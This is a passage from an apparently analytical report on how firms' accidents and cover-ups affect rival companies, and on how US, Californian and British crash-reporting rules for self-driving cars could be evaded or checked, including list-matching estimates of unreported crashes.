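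The recalls had an obvious common cause in lead paint and Chinese factories. In an October 2007 poll, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China, but almost all infant and preschool toys on sale came from there, and the share made elsewhere did not rise. Customers who wanted a safer supplier had few to choose from, so many seem to have bought fewer toys.

Share prices were less informative in this case. From their peak in May 2007 to the end of the year, shares of toy companies with recalls fell by 25.6% and those of toy companies without recalls fell by 7.6%. But 23 of the 25 recalls in the event study had another recall within the surrounding 21 days, so Freedman and colleagues could not separate the effect of a company's own recall from that of a competitor's. They concluded that investors had gradually recognized an industry-wide problem. The recalls also hurt the whole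 sector politically by leading Congress to pass a new product safety law in 2008.

Customers may also group companies by nationality. In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars look cleaner than they were. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compares the change in sales of other German makes with that of non-German makes, and combines this with a model of how buyers choose. It estimates that the scandal cut what consumers would pay for the other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057, and those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

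The second figure is an estimate that depends on a model of what the companies would otherwise have sold. It is large compared with the first because car buyers who have gone off German brands can easily switch to Japanese or American ones. The scandal may have been an opportunity for the Japanese and American brands. Contagion and substitution can both occur in one industry, and which one affects a rival depends on whether customers group it with the firm at fault.

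The Volkswagen scandal was about deception, so its effect on the other German carmakers is evidence of what a discovered cover-up can do to a group of firms. The chemical and nuclear studies mostly measure the effect of the accident itself. Whether shared risk favors concealment depends on the ratio between these two effects (r/q in the earlier model). A car scandal and a reactor failure are too different to provide that ratio. Estimating it would require pairs of similar incidents, one reported honestly and one hidden and then exposed.

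### Self-driving cars after Tempe and after Cruise

Self-driving cars have had two incidents that might have turned the public or regulators against the whole industry. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

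Uber stopped its road tests everywhere, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber did not resume self-driving tests on public roads until December 2018, in Pittsburgh, nine months after the crash. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia paused their own tests, and the start-up NuTonomy paused its tests in Boston at the city's request. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, kept testing. Arizona did not suspend Uber's competitors, and that December Waymo opened a paid ride service in the suburbs of Phoenix, the same metropolitan area as Tempe.

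Nvidia's shares fell by almost 8% on the day news of its pause came out. Technology shares in general also fell sharply that day, and the pause was itself news about Nvidia, so an event study would have to remove both effects before attributing any of the fall to contagion from the crash. Contagion would also be hard to measure for most of the other companies involved. Waymo was a small part of Alphabet and Cruise a small part of General Motors, so even a serious blow to either might hardly have moved the parent's share price. Research on AI incidents faces the same difficulty, because some leading AI developers have been private companies and others are divisions of much larger ones.

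Public fear of self-driving cars rose after Herzberg's death. AAA, the American motoring association, found that the share of US drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year. It rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash, and was still 71% in early 2019. A Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system also died in California five days after the Tempe crash, so the increase may reflect both events. The Tempe crash probably reversed a recent improvement in trust, but fear stayed below its early 2017 level.

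In the second incident, on October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because of what the company had told regulators, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

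Waymo kept operating in the same city. In March 2024, five months after the crash, California allowed it to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Its software recalls, which cover the cars running the affected software, give a rough measure of its fleet. One in February 2024 covered 444 vehicles, and one in December 2025 covered 3,067. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, Tesla had launched a robotaxi service in Austin, and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox had started carrying the public in Las Vegas.

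Public fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise crash. In AAA's surveys, the share of respondents who were afraid was 68% in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. The largest recent increase, from 55% to 68%, came in the year before the crash.

Waymo may have gained some of Cruise's passengers in San Francisco, where it was the obvious alternative. But Waymo was already planning to expand and had a rich parent company, so it is unclear from its growth how much it gained from Cruise's collapse, or whether it would have grown faster had Cruise survived. Still, the episode shows that a company can fail, and even give a false account of a crash, without closing the market to its rivals. Regulators had issued permits to each company separately and could withdraw one without affecting the others.

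Robotaxi companies can still be harmed by their rivals' accidents. The federal rulemaking of 2026 responded to mishaps across the industry, and a series of smaller incidents may harm rivals even though one company's crash did not.

### When accidents spread

An accident seems most likely to harm rivals when outsiders believe the same thing could happen at those firms. Nuclear utilities shared a technology, and toymakers shared a supply chain. But the firms need not actually share a cause, since the other German carmakers lost sales over software that Volkswagen had installed.

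The harm to rivals also depends on whether outsiders can tell firms apart. Parents could not test a toy for lead in the shop, but a passenger in San Francisco could see which company's name was on the car, and a regulator could look up its crash reports. Even when outsiders can tell firms apart, an accident at one can still harm another if the two are similar. In a study of car recalls that Barnett and King cite, General Motors lost more value when Ford or Chrysler announced a recall than the recalling company did. However, Freedman and colleagues mention a 1988 study of recalls that found no significant fall even in the recalling firms' own share prices.

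Familiarity with the technology may also matter. Barnett and King quote two risk researchers who argue that a train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people understand trains, while a small incident in a poorly understood system may look like a warning of catastrophe. The weak reaction to airline crashes is consistent with this argument. If they are right, an industry is most vulnerable to one firm's accident when its technology is new, although self-driving cars got through two notorious crashes without a general shutdown.

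For most incidents, the measured losses are much smaller than those in the previous section's illustration. After chemical accidents, the average loss to similar firms peaked at 1.1% of their value. If investors had feared only total ruin, a loss of that size would mean they saw an added chance of ruin of about one in ninety, whereas the illustration assumed a one-in-ten chance of a shutdown. A firm that expected losses on the measured scale would have much less reason to base its decision to report on the risk to its industry.

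But share prices reflect what investors expected after an accident became public, while a firm's decision to report depends on what its managers expect, which can be very different. A Dow Chemical vice president said that Bhopal had taught the industry that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King take no position on whether the modest losses they measured led the industry to create Responsible Care, but they believe firms worried about what a larger accident could do to their market value. A robotaxi manager deciding what to report after a crash might think of Tempe, after which competitors soon carried on, or of Three Mile Island.

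## What self-driving companies must report by law

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order specifies which crashes a robotaxi company must report and what each report must contain, so a manager has less freedom after a crash than the economic models assume. A company that wants to hide something can break the order or look for gaps in its wording.

### Which crashes count

NHTSA defines a crash as an impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any injury or damage. The car with the automated system does not have to hit anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes without warning and the car behind it swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi company must report the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed. NHTSA explained in 2026 that it wanted an objective definition so that companies would have to make few subjective judgments.

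The order's 30-second window also covers attempts to switch the system on, even if the car rejected them. Without the window, a company could blame the human driver whenever the system handed back control a second before impact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the country, asked NHTSA to cut the window to five seconds to match European rules. A crash eight seconds after the driver took over would then go unreported. NHTSA kept the 30-second window because handing over control takes time and drivers may be confused about which mode the car is in.

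Most of the events that trigger a five-day report are visible to someone outside the company. Hospital staff know when a patient arrives from a crash, and towing firms have their own records. The criteria also cover everyone involved, so a company must report a crash in which only the other car's air bag went off. If the company classified such a crash as minor, an outsider could contradict it.

For minor ADS crashes, which go into the monthly reports, the company's own judgment matters more. It must report a crash if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that, it must report only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The company estimates the damage and gives its own account of who hit whom. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, repairing even a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car with self-driving sensors.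 If so, the threshold exempts few crashes, and a company would struggle to justify a low estimate.

The order covers many crashes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied federal reports on Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within a limited area without a human ready to take over. They judged that only 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The low threshold means a company can argue that fewer crashes are exempt from reporting. But many of the reported crashes probably have no police file, so NHTSA has little to check the company's account against.

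### When a company knows about a crash

The deadline runs from the first allegation, so a company cannot delay its report by saying it is still checking the facts. NHTSA chose this rule to get reports while the evidence is fresh. But the order does not require a company to look for crashes. According to NHTSA, after filing a report a company must pass on new information it receives but does not have to seek any.

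Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, called the reliance on "notice" a significant weakness. It cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that Ford had not designed them to transmit crash data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Because the reporting deadline runs from notice, Ford could have filed weeks after the deaths and still been on time.

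Nothing in this account suggests that Ford was trying to avoid learning about crashes. But the order gives a carmaker no reason to improve its crash detection, which is the same problem Arlen found in corporate criminal law.

Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source, but a company that has received no information still has no notice. Under the proposal, a carmaker could avoid the requirement by leaving the capability out of its cars, though most probably want the data too much for their own engineering to do that.

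### Who must file

The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in 2026. They include carmakers, suppliers of automated driving equipment and software, and operators of self-driving fleets. Each has its own duty to report, so under earlier versions one robotaxi crash could produce three reports. An operator tempted to leave out an awkward fact had to consider whether the software developer would include it.

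Since June 2025, only one of the companies involved in a crash has had to report it, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's case for renewing the order, says duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes confused agency staff. Each company must still make sure that someone has filed, but they no longer have to commit themselves to separate accounts of the same crash. This change matters most when different companies develop the software and run the fleet, because when one company does both, the second report would have come from a carmaker that may have known little about the crash.

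The earlier versions also required companies to file every month, even if they had nothing to report. A small developer that hid its only crash in 2024 would have had to state in writing that it had nothing to report, but now it could hide the crash by not filing. Both are violations, but an employee may be more reluctant to submit a false statement than to leave a form unfiled, and a false statement is better evidence of intent. The change makes little difference for a large robotaxi company that has crashes to report every month.

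### Updates and redactions

A company that learns something new about a serious crash must update its report by the 15th of the following month. This duty covers nine fields of the form, including injury severity, whether the system was engaged, what the car was doing before the crash, and the company's own narrative of events. Each update must be complete in itself, and NHTSA publishes it with a new version number, so readers can see when a company has changed its account.

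NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes but only 4% of those on crashes involving self-driving cars (ADS). Self-driving cars have more sensors and usually send their data to the company, so the first report can be detailed. That data also makes it harder for an ADS company to excuse a serious omission by saying it didn't yet know.

Much of what a dishonest company would want to leave out belongs in the form's free-text narrative. The form has a field for the car's movement before the crash, but a company would have to use the narrative to report a fact like the one Cruise omitted, that its car dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. The narrative is also one of the three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to keep from the public.

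To request confidentiality, the company must put brackets around the words it considers confidential and send a separate letter justifying the request. NHTSA asks companies to keep these requests narrow and may reject them, but it withholds the bracketed text until its chief counsel has decided. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that two Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons.

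Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information to third parties, even state governments. Redacting a crash narrative removes a check on the company's honesty, because witnesses and other drivers who could have spotted a false account can't read it. It also hampers research, since Teoh and colleagues needed the narratives to judge how serious the crashes were.

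### Penalties

The maximum fine grows by $27,874 for each day that a violation continues, up to a cap of $139 million. One unfiled report could cost a company about $10 million after a year and would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap. A company with many unfiled reports could reach it much sooner. NHTSA may settle for far less than the maximum.

In the earlier illustration, a $10 million penalty was enough to make the firm report if the chance of discovery was at least 50%. If the incident also carries a 10% risk of an industry shutdown, whether the firm reports it or is caught concealing it, that chance must be at least about 92% for the same penalty to be enough. The fine is therefore large enough to matter for an ordinary crash, but it may not deter a company from concealing one that it fears could shut down the industry.

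The order does not offer a reduced penalty to a company that comes forward late. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis suggests that it should, since a company that has hidden a crash for a year otherwise has little reason to confess. The third amendment did preserve liability under the earlier versions, so a company that hid a crash in 2022 remained liable after the rules changed.

Individuals may face prosecution under a separate federal law, which Congress passed in 2000 after deaths linked to Firestone tires. It allows up to 15 years in prison for someone who makes false statements in the reports NHTSA requires, specifically intending to mislead the government about a safety defect that has killed or seriously injured people. The law includes a safe harbor for those who did not know their violation would lead to such harm and who correct the record within a reasonable time. Because prosecutors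 must prove specific intent, the offense is narrow and unlikely to cover a manager who never asked for the crash data.

### How the order changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the first version, required a report on every serious crash within one day. Two months later, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) introduced a new online form but did not change what companies had to report. In December 2021, NHTSA (2021) announced that it would allow five days for crashes that were reportable only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. That change took effect in May 2023 with the second amendment, which also revised the definition of "engaged" and clarified "notice" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The third amendment, in force since June 16,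 2025, made much larger changes.

| Requirement | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or pedestrian or cyclist involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days; pedestrian or cyclist must have been struck |
| Air bag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, with limits on minor damage |
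| Second report after ten days | Yes, for serious crashes | Yes, for one-day reports | No |
| Monthly report when there is nothing to declare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate reports from several companies | Yes | Yes | Only if their information differs |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and made mistakes more likely. NHTSA agreed that the deadline was not worth the burden, since its own follow-up often began several days later. It added that most companies already contacted it directly after particularly noteworthy crashes.

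This is a reasonable case for five days if companies are honest, but the extra time may help a dishonest one. A company that must describe a crash within a day commits to an account before it knows what video or witnesses may turn up. After five days, it has a better idea of what it could safely leave out. But a company that has to file quickly can blame omissions on the deadline. The old ten-day report addressed that excuse by requiring the company to revisit its account on a fixed date. Now the company decides for itself whether it has learned anything that requires an update.

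The other changes mostly reduce the number of crashes that companies must report. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's guide to the amendment, gives the example of another vehicle hitting a self-driving car and causing less than $1,000 of damage and no other serious consequence. The company had to report that crash before June 2025 but not afterwards. NHTSA had found that minor bumps rarely gave it anything to act on. Because of these changes, a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 is not by itself evidence that cars became safer or that companies became less honest.

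### The order at the end of 2026

The third amendment runs for three years, until April 2028, but the order also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under US law, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB approval. OMB last approved the order on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA published its request for an extension on March 4, 2026. By May, it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. If so, a company that failed to report a crash during the gap would have had a legal argument for not reporting, regardless of the details of the crash.

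NHTSA received 14 comments on its March request, most of them in favor of keeping the order. Consumer Reports supported the extension and cited its own survey, in which 89% of Americans said self-driving car companies should have to report collisions and other safety incidents to regulators.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to exempt Level 2 cars altogether, arguing that their drivers remain in control and that the agency has other sources of data on defects. It also asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days, and for an end to reports on ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. The alliance argued that such a broad duty should come from a formal rulemaking rather than an order, since Level 2 features were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year.

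The two sides also disagreed about the cost. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of work, shared among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. At the wages it assumes, that costs about $250 per report, or $2.4 million a year across the industry. The alliance replied that companies must also examine every crash they hear about to see whether it must be reported. Under older rules, its members sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022.

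The alliance is probably right that screening costs more than filing, but neither cost gives a company much reason to hide a serious crash, because an investigation or a recall would cost far more. Screening thousands of ambiguous claims is more likely to produce honest mistakes than concealment. The alliance's proposals would reduce disclosure openly and by law, so they are not evidence of concealment. But exempting Level 2 cars would have the same effect on the public record as if all their makers had stopped reporting.

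NHTSA rejected both sides' main proposals and left the order unchanged. It also declined to require independent verification of reports, saying that this would delay them and that the agency can investigate for itself.

NHTSA has also promised to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman reported that the agency planned to publish a proposal before April 2026, when the order was then due to expire, and that it might expand the range of reportable incidents and require companies to disclose their fleet sizes and mileage. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) shows that the proposal was still on the list of planned rules in July 2026, and in a May notice NHTSA wrote only of what would happen "if" it published one. Mileage would help expose missing reports, because NHTSA would have reason to question a company whose cars drove twice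 as far as the year before without an increase in reported crashes.

### California's separate reports

Separately from the federal order, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test self-driving cars to report within ten days any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. The rule sets no minimum amount of damage, so the DMV receives reports of some minor collisions that NHTSA no longer collects. The DMV posts the reports online, including the company's description of what happened, so the public may be able to read a version of a narrative that the company redacted in the federal data.

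California has also required companies that test there to report "disengagements" every year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. This was an attempt to collect near misses, which the federal order leaves out, but the category was open to interpretation. A test driver who takes over early may have prevented a crash or may just have been cautious, and the company decides which. Because the public used the figures to rank companies, each had an incentive to count as few disengagements as it could defend. The reports also did not cover cars in commercial service.

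The DMV's revised rules, proposed in April 2025, replace disengagements with more specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars stuck on the road. These events leave less room for interpretation than whether a driver needed to intervene, because the car's data can show that it braked hard or stood still for ten minutes, and bystanders also see a robotaxi that blocks a junction.

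A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. It collects data on their trips every quarter, and in 2024 it expanded its requirements to cover, among other things, cars that stop and obstruct traffic. These reports mainly help the commission supervise a passenger service, but they also include the distance driven, which is some of the context that the federal order lacks.

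A robotaxi company in San Francisco may therefore have to describe its operations to three agencies, on different forms and at different times. This is expensive, and NHTSA wants to replace the "patchwork" of state requirements with a single federal system. The carmakers' alliance would support a national data repository if it came with a ban on separate state and local reporting. But overlapping reports make concealment riskier, because the agencies can compare them. A company that writes all the reports can still give every agency the same false account. Since July 2026 the state has had another source of information, because police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV.

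California's strongest sanction is suspending a company's permit. For a company whose business is carrying passengers, this can cost far more than a fine, as it did for Cruise. It also gives companies a reason not to report honestly, since the DMV can suspend a permit for an unsafe car as well as for a lie. The threat of suspension discourages concealment only if companies believe that regulators will treat the lie much more severely than the crash.

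### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives individuals much more reason to worry about a false report. A company must accept responsibility for how each type of self-driving vehicle drives. If the vehicle has no human ready to take over, a licensed operator also has duties. Both must give the government safety information, and withholding required information or giving false or misleading information is a crime.

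The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. The company must nominate a person to be responsible for the information it supplies, and prosecutors can charge that person as well as the company. Senior managers who consented to the offense can also be liable.

Criminal liability for managers addresses a problem that fines on companies leave unsolved, because managers remain liable after they change jobs. The Act also allows a defense for those who took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, which gives companies a reason to monitor their vehicles properly. However, managers who could face prison may still avoid learning information that could incriminate them.

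The Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame or liability. An engineer may speak more freely to an inspector who is not looking for someone to punish. The inspectors also have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they do not depend on what the company chooses to report. Britain already investigates air, rail and marine accidents this way. The US equivalent is the NTSB, whose reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, but it investigates only a small share of road crashes.

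Britain has not yet tested any of this on a large fleet. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, and it has left details such as which incidents companies must report, and how quickly, to later regulations. The Act is stricter about lying than the American rules are, but less specific about what companies must disclose.

### The designs compared

| Feature | US federal order (2025 version) | California DMV | California Public Utilities Commission | Britain's 2024 Act |
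|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Specified harms; also minor damage for ADS | Any collision with injury or damage during testing | Operating data and specified incidents | Left to regulations |
| Deadline | 5 days, or monthly for minor ADS crashes | 10 days for collisions | Quarterly | Left to regulations |
| Independent reporters | Usually one; more if their information differs | One, the permit holder | One, the permit holder | The responsible company and, for some vehicles, a licensed operator |
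| Publication | Monthly; three fields may be confidential | Collision reports posted online | Data posted, with redactions | Government reports on overall performance |
| Verification | Comparison with police files, news and complaints; investigations | Follow-up questions; police notices since July 2026 | Follow-up questions and data requests | Powers to demand information; no-blame inspectors |
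| Penalty on the company | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million | Suspension or loss of permit | Fines; suspension or loss of permit | Fines; suspension or loss of authorization |
| Personal liability | Only under separate criminal law | Only under general law | Only under general law | Up to 2 years in prison, or 14 if the danger kills or seriously injures someone |

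## How many incidents go unreported

Comparing two incomplete lists of the same kind of incident can show roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists count fish this way. They catch and mark some, return them to the lake, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose a company has reported 80 crashes to a regulator, the police have files on 50 crashes involving its cars, and 40 crashes appear on both lists. The company reported 40 of the 50 crashes that the police knew about, or 80%. If it also reported 80% of the crashes the police did not know about, then its 80 reports are 80% of the total, which must be 100:

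total = (first list × second list) / overlap = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The company therefore failed to report 20 crashes. Ten are certain, because the police have files on them. The other ten are an estimate of how many crashes appear on neither list.

### How the estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes that a crash in the police files is no more likely than any other to reach the company's list. In practice, a crash that sends someone to hospital tends to reach both lists, while a scraped bumper tends to reach neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimated total is too low. The invented figures below show how large the error can be.

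| Crashes | True number | Reported by the company | In police files | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 80 | 72 | 44 | 39.6 |
| Minor | 120 | 8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The totals on each list and the overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100. But there were 200 crashes, and the company failed to report 120 of them instead of 20.

Concealment causes the same kind of error. A company has the most reason to hide a crash that no outsider saw, so it will probably report a larger share of the crashes in police files than of other crashes. The method is therefore likely to underestimate the number of unreported crashes when a company is hiding some.

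If researchers fail to recognize that two records describe the same crash, they will overestimate how many crashes went unreported. Missing eight of the 40 pairs reduces the overlap to 32 and raises the estimated total from 100 to 125. The company then appears to have left out 45 crashes instead of 20.

This mistake is easy to make with the federal crash data. In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) complained of many duplicate records, which often contained different information about the same crash. It asked the agency to keep crash identifiers consistent from one release to the next and to stop companies from redacting entire narratives. It also did not understand why some companies had redacted road names, which other crash databases include.

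### Crashes that never reach the police

Police records are an obvious second list, but they are far from complete even for ordinary cars. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Blincoe and colleagues that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. Some may have caused too little damage to require a report, but about a third of crashes that injured someone also went unreported.

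Studies that link police files to hospital records find similar gaps. According to *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026), police data are particularly likely to miss crashes that involve only one vehicle, cause less severe injuries, or hurt people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Human drivers may leave a crash unreported to avoid a fine or a higher insurance premium, but they have no industry to protect. Widespread underreporting alone is therefore not a sign that anyone fears an industry-wide loss.

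Police files are even less useful for robotaxis, because most crashes in the federal data are minor. If the police have files only on the 22% that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting, a company could hide ten of every 100 crashes and a comparison with police files would not reveal it.

### What the self-driving lists show

No one seems to have published a study of how many individual self-driving crashes in the federal reports also appear in California's collision reports, police files or insurance claims. Researchers have instead tended to merge the lists or compare crash rates.

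*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined federal and state data on driverless cars in San Francisco from March 2022 to July 2023. Cruise held two state permits, one for a pilot service and one for full deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission received crash reports only under the deployment permit. The study calculated the number of pilot crashes by subtracting the crashes reported to the state from Cruise's total in the federal data.

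This method works only if both lists are complete. Suppose Cruise had filed 60 federal reports and 40 state reports, which implies 20 pilot crashes. If it had left five deployment crashes out of its state reports, only 15 of those 20 would have been pilot crashes, and nobody would have noticed the error.

Teoh and colleagues found that the federal list's 1,692 records of crashes involving Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. Companies had updated their reports, and often several companies had reported the same crash. General Motors, for instance, filed a duplicate report for each Cruise incident, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers also filed duplicates.

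About a quarter of the 977 incidents happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes. In one, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The rules at the time covered any physical contact, but some of these reports suggest that companies filed when in doubt. That is some evidence that companies don't generally hide minor incidents, though we can infer little from it about serious ones.

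The list contained no fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues assumed that none was missing, because a death in a crash with a self-driving car would have attracted a lot of media attention. This is an informal version of list-matching, with the news as the second list. It works well for deaths but badly for minor damage, which rarely makes the news.

Cruise reported a higher share of serious crashes than other companies, but this is not good evidence that it hid minor ones. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Leaving out minor crashes would raise this share, but so would having worse crashes. The share also depends on where the cars drive, ranging from 18% on roads with speed limits of up to 25 miles per hour to 44% on roads with limits above 45.

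Waymo publishes its own list of crashes, but the list is of little use for finding crashes missing from the federal reports. According to its release notes of March 2025, Waymo (2025) builds the list from NHTSA's file and labels each crash with its federal identifier, so the two should agree almost perfectly even if Waymo had failed to report many crashes. In September, Waymo (2025) also stopped displaying its comparisons with police-reported crashes, though the results can still be downloaded. It did so partly because Californian police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property.

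Insurance claims are more useful because the person who suffered the loss has a reason to file. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes research in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo had hidden many crashes that hurt other people, many of those people would still have filed claims, so concealment on that scale seems unlikely. But a comparison of rates can't reveal a few missing reports, and an empty robotaxi that hits a curb may produce no claim.

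### Why carmakers that collect less data look safer

The number of crashes involving Level 2 systems that a carmaker reports depends heavily on how much data its cars send back. CarExpert's *Tesla accounts for most US driver assist crashes* breaks down the first figures from NHTSA's crash-reporting order, released in 2022. Of 392 Level 2 crashes, manufacturers learned of 258 from telematics, the data that cars transmit automatically to their manufacturer, and 139 from complaints or claims. (Those add up to more than 392, so a few crashes probably had more than one source.) Police and media reports accounted for only a small number.

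Two carmakers whose Level 2 cars each have 1,000 reportable crashes a year can report different totals without breaking the rules. One that receives crash data from most of its cars might learn of 900, while one that relies on complaints, lawsuits and news stories might learn of 100. If both report every crash they know of, the first appears to have nine times as many.

If the second carmaker started collecting crash data, its count could rise ninefold in a year, and the press might well report that its cars had become dangerous. Arlen showed that fines can discourage a company from looking for its own wrongdoing. Such publicity could have the same effect, even without fines.

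A comparison with robotaxis suggests that many Level 2 crashes could be going unreported. NHTSA expects 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes a year, and 2,810 five-day reports of crashes involving self-driving cars. But there are only thousands of robotaxis, while according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's figures, Level 2 steering assistance is available in about half of the roughly 16 million new vehicles sold in the United States each year.

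Much of this difference has innocent explanations. Robotaxis drive themselves for most of their working day, whereas many owners use Level 2 features only on some trips. The rules also require robotaxi companies to report crashes in which a vehicle only needed towing. Still, some of the difference probably comes from Level 2 crashes that manufacturers never heard about, and the totals can't show how much.

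In April 2025, when the government announced that it would keep but narrow its crash reporting order, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) said that many companies had "drastically underreported crashes", but it gave no estimate. Consumer Reports later cited two fatal crashes that Ford was slow to learn about, which shows that a carmaker can be unaware even of deaths. Two cases don't establish how often this happens, and Ford did eventually hear about both.

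In its reply to NHTSA, the carmakers' alliance argued that the data were unsuitable for comparing companies because they don't account for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. The alliance did not argue that the record was complete.

In an argument about workload, the alliance also said that NHTSA's figure of 3,704 was too low for the number of crashes likely to occur. This may have helped Consumer Reports' case. NHTSA answered that the figure matched the number of reports it was receiving. If both were right, many crashes were going unreported, but the alliance may have been including crashes that fell below the reporting threshold.

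The carmakers' point about comparisons is a good one, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes it too. A system that drives more miles or in harder conditions has more opportunities to crash, so a crash count reflects both how the system behaves and how much it is used. NHTSA could correct for distance if it collected mileage from every company, but it declined to in 2026, saying the order was an early-warning system and not a scorecard.

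Companies can publish safety comparisons that outsiders struggle to check. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of using misleading and incomplete statistics to promote its Full Self-Driving system, which drivers must supervise. Goodall (2023) had already pointed out in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* that manufacturers generally report crash rates using their own metrics and limited data.

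List-matching works especially badly for Level 2 crashes because outsiders often don't know whether the system was on. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek has matched some of Tesla's redacted federal reports of fatal crashes to local news stories by comparing the time, city, vehicle and outcome, and checking that no other crash that month fits. In the cases it has confirmed, the public knew about the crash but learned only from the federal report that one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems had been engaged.

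Without Tesla's reports, a search of the local press would not have identified these as Level 2 crashes. The manufacturer's own data may be the only reliable evidence that a report was due. This is one reason NHTSA has to question companies directly, as it did when it asked Tesla to explain its late reports.

### How to lower a disengagement count

California's old disengagement reports depended even more on the company's judgment, because companies could disagree about when a test driver "had to" take over.

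Suppose test drivers cover 10,000 miles and take control 100 times:

- In 10 cases, the system fails.
- In 20, the driver takes over, and a simulation afterwards shows that the car would have hit something.
- In 30, the driver takes over because the situation feels unsafe, but the simulation shows that the car would have coped.
- In 40, the driver takes over at a place where the company had told drivers to do so, such as roadworks.

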